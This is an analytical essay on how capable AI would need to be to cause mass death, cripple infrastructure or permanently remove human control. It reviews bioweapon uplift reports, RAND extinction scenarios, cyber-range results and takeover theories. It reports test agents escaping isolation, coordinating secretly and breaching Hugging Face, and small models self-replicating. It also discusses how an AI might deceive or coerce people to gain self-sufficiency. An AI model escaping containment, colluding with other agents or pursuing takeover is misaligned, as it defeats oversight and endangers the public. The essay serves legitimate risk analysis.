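Trained, well-funded groups are more dangerous users than determined novices, and developers now give them more attention in *system cards*, the safety reports they publish with new models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

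These assessments matter because Anthropic reported significant uplift from its own products despite having a commercial reason to play down the danger. But "significant" is imprecise and could mean that a project takes ten months instead of twelve. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model can therefore help an attacker a great deal and still fall below the new threshold.

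There has been little outside checking. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known weapons. This doesn't necessarily contradict the laboratory trial, because the models are newer, most of the participants lacked even a basic technical background, and a company can treat a model as dangerous as a precaution, without having shown that it is. MCNAIR also notes that, to its knowledge, the newest automated test for the higher threshold dates from May 2026. A review of a developer's evidence is useful, but a large independent trial with skilled participants and current models would be much more informative.

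A relative increase in the chance of success can mislead if the starting chance is left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has a one-in-a-million chance of making a working biological weapon and an expert team has a one-in-ten chance. AI that makes the novice four times as likely to succeed adds three chances in a million. AI that makes the team only 1.2 times as likely to succeed adds two in a hundred, nearly 7,000 times as much. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about states, which may gain less in relative terms but can do more with each gain. But novices far outnumber expert teams, and some of the people who want to kill indiscriminately are novices.

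A misaligned AI acting on its own might know more virology than any one person and run thousands of copies through the night, but it would have to deceive or pay people, or control machines, to do the physical work. Automation could make controlling machines easier. Chan and colleagues describe a test in which scripts written by a small OpenAI model directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly in three experiments, and another system whose robot arms grew cells about as well as people do. Researchers have also used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that experimenters then made and confirmed, and causing a pandemic would take much more than a working genome.

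### Why killing everyone is a different problem

The gap between a billion deaths and extinction is better measured by counting survivors than deaths. Extinction would multiply the death toll by only about eight, which makes the step look small, but the number of survivors would have to fall from more than seven billion to zero.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. A few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, an attack would have to kill about 99.99995% of people. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because they would live in remote places or would have isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an argument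 that humanity would go extinct must also show why attempts to intervene and adapt would fail.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer et al., May 2025) tests the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It looks for counterexamples involving nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate. It doesn't consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone, or catastrophes short of extinction.

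Vermeer and colleagues concluded that nuclear war would probably not kill everyone. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all. They also expected some people to survive the resulting soot and fallout. Vermeer is fairly confident about this. Such a war would still be among the worst events in history.

Disease was harder to dismiss. The RAND team thought that people or AI could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality. But to cause extinction, an AI would also have to make and spread the pathogens, then find and kill the isolated communities that survived. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

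The climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary carbon emissions would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat", though the team was unsure what AI would contribute. Someone would have to produce these gases on an enormous scale for a long time and conceal both the purpose and the effects.

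Across all three scenarios, the team concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and keep operating without humans to maintain it. The first is a goal, so only the other three count towards the minimum capability required. The last is especially demanding, because today's AI depends on human maintenance and would stop working partway through the killing. An AI that wanted only to kill 10 million people would not need to meet that last requirement.

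Vermeer's team examined each method mostly on its own. They accept that an attacker might combine methods, and that a somewhat less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear weapons then hit the surviving populations. A much smaller human population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, notes that some past cataclysms might wipe out humans if they happened now, when there are billions of us.

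### Taking control first

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to three methods, and that RAND's team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than themselves. This is a fair criticism of any claim that extinction is impossible. It is less useful for estimating the minimum capability needed, because an unspecified method could require any level of ability. One reader made a similar complaint and asked for a concrete example.

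The group's better argument is that an AI could take control first and kill people afterwards. The group cites the Netherlands, a country of nine million, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. Whoever has secure control over humanity can then cause extinction by almost any means and over any length of time, without a weapon that reaches everyone at once.

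If this is right, there are at least two routes to extinction, and the minimum capability needed is whatever the easier one requires. An AI might find it easier to gain control than to kill the people in the last isolated villages of a ruined world. But the Dutch example leaves out much of what made the surrender possible. Germany had an army in the country, could bomb more cities and had people to run an occupation. The Netherlands was also free again five years later because other countries were still fighting. To rule everyone instead of killing them, an AI would need some equivalent of that army and would have to avoid a similar defeat.

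### What forecasters expect

Forecasters also think extinction is much less likely than catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts exchanged arguments and estimated risks to humanity. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%.

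The superforecasters thus considered catastrophe about six times as likely as extinction, and the experts considered it four times as likely. These ratios seem small given how hard it would be to kill the last few thousand people. Perhaps many forecasters imagined an AI so powerful that, if it could kill a tenth of humanity, it could often kill the rest. Their threshold for catastrophe was about 800 million deaths, far above 10 million, so the tournament provides little information about smaller disasters that would still be global catastrophes. Vermeer writes that forecasts often give AI a 0 to 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and questions how useful such predictions are for policy.

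These estimates are four years old, and nobody will be able to check them for a long time. They combine what AI will be able to do, whether anyone will build it and whether it will be hostile, so we cannot infer the minimum capability needed from them. They do show that people who considered both outcomes regarded them as distinct.

### Is the floor for mass killing low?

The argument that the minimum AI capability needed is low builds on Sotala's point that one crucial capability can be enough. Natural pandemics have killed more than 10 million people without any intelligence directing them. An AI with exceptional biological skill might supply what a competent team lacks, and Anthropic's reports suggest that models already give such teams real help. An AI that had escaped its operators' control could supply the patience and planning that many would-be attackers lack, and could work with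 hired people for months.

Sceptics can point to how rarely anyone has succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo had resources that few terrorists will ever have, but it fell far short of its ambitions. In Hong's trial, about 95% of the people with AI failed to complete three tasks in a laboratory stocked for them. Mass killing also takes many steps in sequence, and a serious failure at any of them can end the project.

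How much AI changes the outcome depends on which steps it helps with. Take a hypothetical project with six steps, each with a 70% chance of success. The whole project succeeds about 12% of the time. If AI raises every step to 85%, this rises to 38%, so modest help with every step can triple the risk. But if one step has only a 5% chance and AI does nothing for it, the project can't succeed more than 5% of the time, however much AI helps with the others. People who think catastrophe is hard to cause expect there to be such a step, usually in obtaining materials or producing a pathogen that works outside the laboratory. People who think it takes little AI capability expect AI or automation to make that step easier.

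Few groups have ever tried to kill millions of people with a disease, so the historical record is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it seems. The failures show that the task is difficult for the people who attempt it, who are seldom the best scientists. Most skilled scientists have had no wish to try. The protection so far has therefore depended more on scientists' motives than on the difficulty of the task, and an AI that could do the skilled work itself would remove it.

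The evidence up to at least mid-2025 favours those who doubt that AI helps novices much. The evidence on well-equipped teams is much less reassuring, though it comes mainly from developers, and nobody has measured how far AI shortens the whole path to a weapon. A misaligned AI working alone still faces the physical obstacles, so at present it would probably need to be more capable to kill 10 million people than a model assisting a skilled team would. Laboratory automation would narrow that difference even if the model itself did not improve. Checks on DNA orders defend against both kinds of attacker, but Chan and colleagues warn that older screening methods look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and AI can produce working sequences that look quite different.

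## What it takes to cripple infrastructure

Skill with software would take a misaligned AI much further in attacking a country's infrastructure than in biology, because it would not need a laboratory. The companies that run power grids, hospitals and ports already have computers on the internet. But infrastructure also includes transformers, pumps and people who can work them by hand. To cripple it, an attacker has to get into a system, interrupt the service it supports, and do damage that lasts despite repairs. Nearly all the evidence from 2026 is about the first of these steps.

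### Getting into a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", which are mock computer networks for attack practice. On a range called "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

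Ten attempts are too few to show that the May checkpoint was twice as good. Three successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in 10 are compatible with a rate of about 26% to 88%.

Progress is clearer on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs pumps, valves and turbines. At first no model could finish it. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 got stuck on the early steps in an ordinary office network, not on the control system itself. By May the newer Mythos checkpoint finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

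AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which raises the yearly increase from just under threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, though AISI does not know whether their results are the start of a faster trend.

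CyberScoop describes the ranges as small, undefended networks, so nobody is watching for an intruder. A 32-step attack gives a real security team up to 32 chances to notice something. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance (an invented figure) of spotting and stopping the attack at each step. The chance of getting through all 32 is then 0.95³² = 19%, so a model that succeeds 60% of the time on an undefended network would succeed about 12% of the time on a defended one. AISI accepts that its results don't show how models would perform against defended systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Even at 12%, an AI that could attack hundreds of networks at once might do a lot of harm, at least until its failures alerted everyone else.

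### Getting into a real one

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, found an unknown flaw in the system that should have kept them off the internet. METR, an independent evaluator, later found that about 1,200 agents had set up an improvised message board, although OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

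The agents used exposed credentials and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, and gained full administrator access to one, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. They reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or service availability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected unusual activity on its own side.

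OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards so that the test would show their full ability, and the safety classifiers were off (Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*). The breach is therefore weak evidence about what the public version of a model would do, but much better evidence about ability, because the target was a real company with defences.

The people who ran the test may well be to blame for the breach, as some experts argue, but a poorly secured test is still a realistic setting, since many organisations that might one day run such agents will be no more careful than OpenAI was. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra says the isolation was extremely lax and the agents did what their training had rewarded. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade,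 a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, calls the breach negligence.

Three Anthropic models also broke into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar incident in August, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. Agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had also turned a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki into a message board with about 18,000 posts. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public store of software packages, in May.

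Criminals and spies are using AI agents as well. In November, Google's security teams described an operation that compared popular web applications before and after a security update to look for the flaw it fixed, then wrote an attack and launched it with no human involved. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that this was the first such case Google had seen. The operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google found that the agents' methods were familiar and only their speed and scale were new. The tools leave a lot of traces, which makes them easier to catch, though Google expects them to become stealthier.

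Familiar defences still help because AI agents use familiar attack methods. The experts in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that well-established security controls can largely contain the threat. That depends on people applying the controls faster than agents can exploit the gaps.

### From a break-in to an interruption

None of these incidents stopped an essential service. To stop a service, an attacker has to disable something it cannot run without, which need not be the control system. In 2021, criminals locked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company, and the company shut down its pipeline as a precaution. Within days, petrol stations across the south-eastern United States ran out of fuel. The criminals wanted money and had shown no sign of being able to operate a pipeline.

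Where the operator is badly prepared, interrupting a service probably doesn't take much more capability than breaking into it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that AI could paralyse the internet, accepts in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that an agent might break into a power station or use a worker's credentials to order a shutdown. The May result on "Cooling Tower" also supports this, though it comes from a simulation.

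The lack of an AI-caused catastrophe so far is some evidence against the danger, as people often argue, but it mostly comes from models with their safeguards on, whose users had little reason to attack a grid. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June and mentions sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 performs about as well on many cyber tests and that its release brought no catastrophe. People can also be too quick to blame AI for outages. When failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase in November 2026, a US cabinet secretary passed on a theory that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug.

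### Damage that outlasts repair

The best-documented cyberattack on a power grid took place in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Attackers whom the United States later identified as Russian military intelligence had spent months inside the networks of three regional electricity companies. They took over the operators' controls and disconnected substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled equipment that the companies used to control substations remotely. Engineers drove to the substations and restored everyone's power by hand within about six hours.

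A skilled state team with months to prepare broke in and cut the power, but the blackout lasted less than a day. The lines and transformers were undamaged, so engineers only had to reconnect them, though the companies had to run their networks with limited automation for months afterwards.

Software can break machinery too. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2009. But its makers knew that one plant in great detail, and Iran replaced the machines within months. An attack on Kyiv's grid in 2016 cut power to part of the city for about an hour. Analysts at the security firm Dragos concluded that the attackers had also meant to damage equipment but had made mistakes.

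To cripple a country's grid for months, an attacker would need to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace. Large transformers are the usual example, because manufacturers have recently quoted waits of two years or more. Utilities keep some spares and can reroute power around a few losses, so the attacker would need to hit many sites quickly, before operators disconnected the rest. The sites differ in age, layout and manufacturer, and have devices that disconnect equipment when it is about to overheat or overload.

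One advantage an AI would have over a human team is that it could keep attacking while crews made repairs. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 substations are down and crews restore 30 a day. They finish in 10 days. If the AI disables 10 more each day, they need 15 days, and if it disables 30 a day, they never finish. The Ukrainian engineers avoided this problem by working the switches by hand, where no software could interfere. Doing the same elsewhere would require equipment that still has manual controls and enough staff who know how to use them. Grids that depend more on automation may be worse off.

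A long blackout therefore requires detailed engineering knowledge of many installations, access to them at about the same time, and some way to slow the repairs. An AI could have all this without being superhuman in most other fields. This combination seems well beyond what any model has shown in public, because AISI's ranges test a simplified control system and do not test repair.

### How far a blackout is from mass death

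Even a blackout that lasts for months may kill far fewer than 10 million people, the threshold for a global catastrophe. Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. The government's official death count is 2,975, based on deaths above the normally expected number over the first six months. It includes people the hurricane killed in other ways, so it overstates the effect of the blackout.

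The island had about 3.3 million people, so about 0.09% of them died. If the same share of people died in a worldwide blackout, the toll would be about 7 million, still short of a global catastrophe. But Puerto Rico received generators, fuel, food and repair crews from outside, and many people left for the mainland. In a blackout across several continents, nobody could send help, and clean water and food deliveries might stop, so the death rate could be many times higher. An attacker who wanted to kill millions of people through a blackout would therefore have to cut off outside help too.

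### How an outage spreads

An attacker may not have to disable everything directly if one failure leads to others. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish common-mode failure, in which several services fail because they share a weakness, from propagation, in which one service's failure brings down others that depend on it. The worldwide computer outage of July 2024, which was not caused by an attack, was mostly common-mode. A security company sent out a faulty update, and airlines, hospitals, banks and government offices that used its software went down together.

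The North American blackout of August 2003 spread from a local fault. Alarm software at an Ohio utility had failed, so its operators didn't realise they were losing power lines. The remaining lines became overloaded and disconnected in turn, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. Most had it back within two days. Power stations had disconnected themselves to avoid damage. This spread the blackout but also made it short, because the machines were intact. The protective devices that let an interruption spread therefore also make lasting damage harder to cause.

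Power cuts can also cause further power cuts. In Texas in February 2021, cold weather and power cuts shut down equipment that supplies natural gas, and gas-fired power stations then ran short of fuel. For a local outage to spread nationally in this way, neighbouring grids would have to lack spare capacity or fail to isolate the problem, and hospitals, waterworks and telephone networks would have to run out of battery power or fuel before electricity returned. If telephones failed, repair crews would also find it harder to coordinate.

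Shared dependence makes the worst case more likely even if it doesn't change the average. Sienicki and Sienicki express this with the rule that expected losses add up whether or not they are independent:

E[L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ] = E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[Lₙ]

where each L is the loss in one area. Suppose each of ten regions has a 1% chance of a month-long blackout in a given year. On average 0.1 regions lose power each year. If the causes are independent, the chance that all ten lose power in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or practically zero. If all ten depend on one piece of software that fails everywhere at once, it is 1%. The losses themselves would also be worse, because no region could lend its repair crews to another.

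AI could add to the risk to infrastructure in two ways. An attacker could use it to look for the software that the most services share, so that one successful attack has wide effects. And if many utilities handed decisions to the same model, that model could become a shared weakness even without an attack. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that he worries less about a takeover of the internet than about an out-of-control AI unintentionally causing an industrial disaster.

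### Amodei's warning about the internet

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most prominent warning in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow as AI became more powerful. He wrote that the Hugging Face breach did minimal economic damage, but that a swarm with "greater capabilities but a similar level of misalignment" could have caused a catastrophe (quoted in Tom's Guide, *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*).

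The warning describes what a swarm could do, not what it will do, and includes no death toll. Damage of $500 billion would be a twentieth of the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic count as a global catastrophe. It would score 79 on Apollo Research's scale, well inside the Bounded range. The deadline falls between March and September 2027, so nobody can check the warning yet.

Many security professionals think the claim goes too far. Misra told CBS News that the internet's diversity protects it, because it has millions of routers from different manufacturers running different systems and no central switch. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Amodei gave few details. Others think Amodei is right about the danger, even if the wording is too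 strong. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel argues that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. The 2024 outage supports his argument, because one provider's mistake had a global effect.

The strongest technical objection is that a swarm of AI agents needs a model and the chips to run it, while an ordinary botnet runs on its victims' machines at almost no cost. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, calls this requirement "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that provides a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off. Attackers who use an open model have to find the computing power themselves.

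Attackers can steal some AI computing power. Google's researchers described intruders who broke into cloud accounts and ran up AI charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in the worst cases. In one case, intruders used stolen credentials to make millions of requests in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the credentials. Large-scale theft is possible, but it is easy to notice and the victim can usually stop it.

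Anthropic tried to answer the objection in October with experiments on fairly small models, which need less powerful hardware. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), the models could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves from one machine to another but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. They did spread across a simplified test network. Anthropic suggested that such models could develop the necessary abilities by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

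Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports that other experts share Anthropic's concern. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Centre for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the scenario is worth studying but would not treat it as a prediction, because nobody knows how likely it is.

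A model small enough to run on cheap devices is harder to shut down than a large model such as Mythos Preview, but probably worse at hacking. The experiments don't remove this trade-off, and the warning doesn't address it. The strongest models need data-centre chips, which are scarce and have owners who can switch them off. The warning becomes much more plausible if small models catch up with the large ones of 2026, or if a swarm can take over data centres and keep control of them.

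A persistent botnet would also need electricity and working networks. An AI that relied on a botnet to keep running would lose many of its computers in a long blackout, so it would have a reason to leave the grid alone until it was self-sufficient.

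## What it takes to remove human control for good

Even an AI that had hijacked most of the internet would run on electricity that people generate and hardware that people repair. To remove human control permanently, it would have to overcome people's resistance, defeat every later attempt to regain control, and keep running without help that people are free to withdraw.

An AI would not need to hold power or maintain itself to cause mass death. If an AI released a contagious disease and its operators shut the AI down the next morning, the disease would keep spreading. The AI would have had to get past some defences, but nobody would have to obey it afterwards. A long blackout is a little closer to a contest for control, because the attacker may have to keep working against repair crews, but the blackout would last months and affect only some services.

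An AI that killed every human and then destroyed itself would also end human control permanently, without ruling anyone. But Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that the AI would first have to keep running without human maintenance to finish the killing.

Holding power for good is much harder than seizing it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes a definition of loss of control in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and only the impossible cases are permanent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI ruling the world has a 1% chance each year of losing power to people. It would then have a 37% chance of keeping power for a century and less than a 1% chance of keeping it for 500 years. To have a 90% chance of keeping power for a thousand years, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about 1 in 9,500.

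This assumes that the risk stays the same, but an AI that had disarmed its opponents might become safer over time. If the risk started at 1% and halved every decade, the AI would have about an 82% chance of never losing power to people. Its control would not have to be perfect at first, as long as its position kept improving. (Losing power to another AI would not give it back to humans.)

### What people could lose

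In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Philosophical Quarterly, 2025), the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. *Domination* means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent, has power over them but does not dominate them. *Incapacitation* means that people lose the ability to build good lives, for example because they can't get food and shelter or form relationships. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

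Permanent disempowerment is most like irreversible disenfranchisement, and it doesn't require incapacitation. Bales describes a future in which people run a flourishing society on Earth while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Those people could live well but have no say in most of what civilisation does.

He rejects the argument that any power AI gains must be power that humans lose. A researcher who cures cancer gains the power to do more without taking power from anyone. Many different goals might lead an AI system to want that kind of power, but it does not follow that the system would rule people. It would need a reason to, such as using human labour or preventing people from switching it off.

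Those reasons may apply only to AIs of middling strength. A weak AI can't control people, and a very strong one may have little use for their labour and little to fear from them. Bales calls the range between the "Goldilocks zone" and accepts that it might not exist. An AI in that zone might also prefer trade to force, since people could retaliate with the help of other AIs. A very strong AI could still disempower people by taking the resources they need, whether or not it wanted to rule them.

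Goals matter too. Bales finds large-scale disenfranchisement more plausible if an AI has goals that stretch far into the future and take vast resources.

Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment require "extremely strong forms of AI empowerment", and that the case for expecting this is speculative. His conclusion supports the view that permanent disempowerment would take highly capable AI, but it doesn't establish how capable. He assumes that AI systems will gain substantial power and asks what would follow. He counts power that people hand over, so "extremely strong" describes an AI's position in the world as well as its ability. If people handed over power gradually, AI systems might face no resistance.

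### An AI that needs nobody

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed a concrete milestone for the self-maintenance that AIs would need. A *self-sufficient AI* population is a set of AI systems and their supporting physical infrastructure that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the AIs' chips, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain everything. Cotra thinks this is a clearer forecasting target than "artificial general intelligence", which people define in very different ways.

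Just to keep running, the AIs would need robots to repair and eventually replace power stations, the grid and data centres. Making copies would be easy at first, because better software could fit more AIs onto the same chips, but after that they would need more chips. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build new data centres and power stations.

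Growing for centuries would be harder still. The AIs would run short of materials and have to find substitutes. They might have to cope with heat and pollution from their own factories, and protect themselves from geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra expects that sustaining this growth would take science and technology far beyond what humans have now.

Self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. Even if an AI were capable of running every power station and factory, people might still be doing that work. If they died, the AI would have to build and deploy enough robots to replace them before the electricity failed. Cotra allows that it might find a creative solution. She also expects companies to automate the AI industry within a couple of years of this becoming technically possible, because it would save them time and money.

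An AI that killed everyone before this point would destroy itself. Power stations would shut down without fuel or staff, and nobody would replace broken equipment. Cotra writes that such AIs "would be taking themselves down with us". The risk of destroying itself gives an AI much less reason not to kill 10 million people, since power stations and chip factories kept working through the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed more than that.

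A takeover also doesn't strictly require self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks AI systems might keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. They might also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret.

### From limping along to doing better without people

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, Cotra divides automation into stages by asking what would happen to an industry if all the people in it left. In farming, output would fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000, because tractors don't plant crops by themselves. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people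 left. Chess has already reached supremacy because a human partner adds nothing to a strong computer.

Suppose an industry normally produces 100 units. AI is adequate if the industry would produce 3 units without people. AI has passed parity if the industry would produce 30 without people but only 20 without AI. AI has reached supremacy if the industry would produce 105 without people.

Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She wouldn't be very surprised if AI research had already reached adequacy, and expects it to do so in the next couple of years. She guesses that parity would take another couple of years and supremacy one year after that. AI systems would then learn physical skills much faster, and automating production would mostly require building enough robots and installing AI in enough places.

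Adequacy in AI production is roughly the point at which AIs become barely self-sufficient. Cotra puts supremacy "well past" it. She thinks that at that point every country would rely on a fully automated military and AIs could trivially take over the world if they wanted to. Between adequacy and supremacy, AIs might be able to sustain themselves but not to conquer anyone. For example, an AI economy running at 3% of normal output could survive in a world without people but still lose a war against people who had the other 97%.

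### Hands, repairs and know-how

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI could operate without humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years and could come sooner. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

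Lee's doubts are mostly about the physical world. Six years before the debate, he saw small robots delivering lunch at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere, even though he thinks the hardware needed no major breakthrough. Self-driving taxis have also spread slowly.

One problem is that humanoid robots can walk and dance but struggle to pick up a fragile object without crushing it. Human hands have many touch sensors and can move very precisely. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to collect the data needed to train robots in this kind of skill. She added that other people expect different sensors to make up for this, as radar and lidar do for self-driving cars.

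Cotra thinks AI limits robots more than hardware does, and asks whether engineers are unable to build a great robot hand or whether building one is just unprofitable. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though people might have to redesign machines to have bigger knobs.

Lee returns most often to the problem of repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. He thinks that for most jobs, companies will prefer to have a simpler machine do most of the work and a person do the rest. Even if machines did 99% of every job, the AI would still depend on people.

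On a rough calculation, poor durability would delay having 100 million humanoid robots at work by about six years. Cotra's starting point was about 10,000 robots a year. If production doubled every year and no robot ever wore out, the total would pass 1 million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth. If each robot lasted only a week, there would not be 100 million working at once until about the twentieth year. Twenty years of uninterrupted doubling is the bigger assumption, and the number of robots needed matters just as much.

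Lee's last objection is that factories, like biology laboratories, depend on tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left behind the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. An AI that had read everything would not know these things either.

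Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that AIs may learn well enough to figure it out by trial and error. Lee is less sure that automation would be profitable, since factories have probably automated their routine tasks already. Trial and error also takes time, and an AI that had just lost its human workers might have very little time before its power supply failed. The AI would be at much less risk if it had learned the work while people were still there.

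Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might avoid the need for robots by directing research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. Developing such machines would also require far more scientific ability than operating existing factories, so this route doesn't lower the minimum capability needed.

### Using human hands

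An AI without good robots could have people do the physical work. Cotra asked Lee to imagine workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. The workers wouldn't need special training because the AI would have the expertise. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way a decade or longer before robots could replace everyone affordably, but he doesn't think people would put up with it.

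They also disagree about how many people an AI civilisation would need. Cotra suggests that one with millions of robots might need only thousands, to do odd jobs as people do in highly automated factories. Lee thinks tens of millions is more realistic, though he isn't sure of the number. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't. Somebody also has to be on site to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. These jobs are spread around the world, so one small colony of workers could not do them all.

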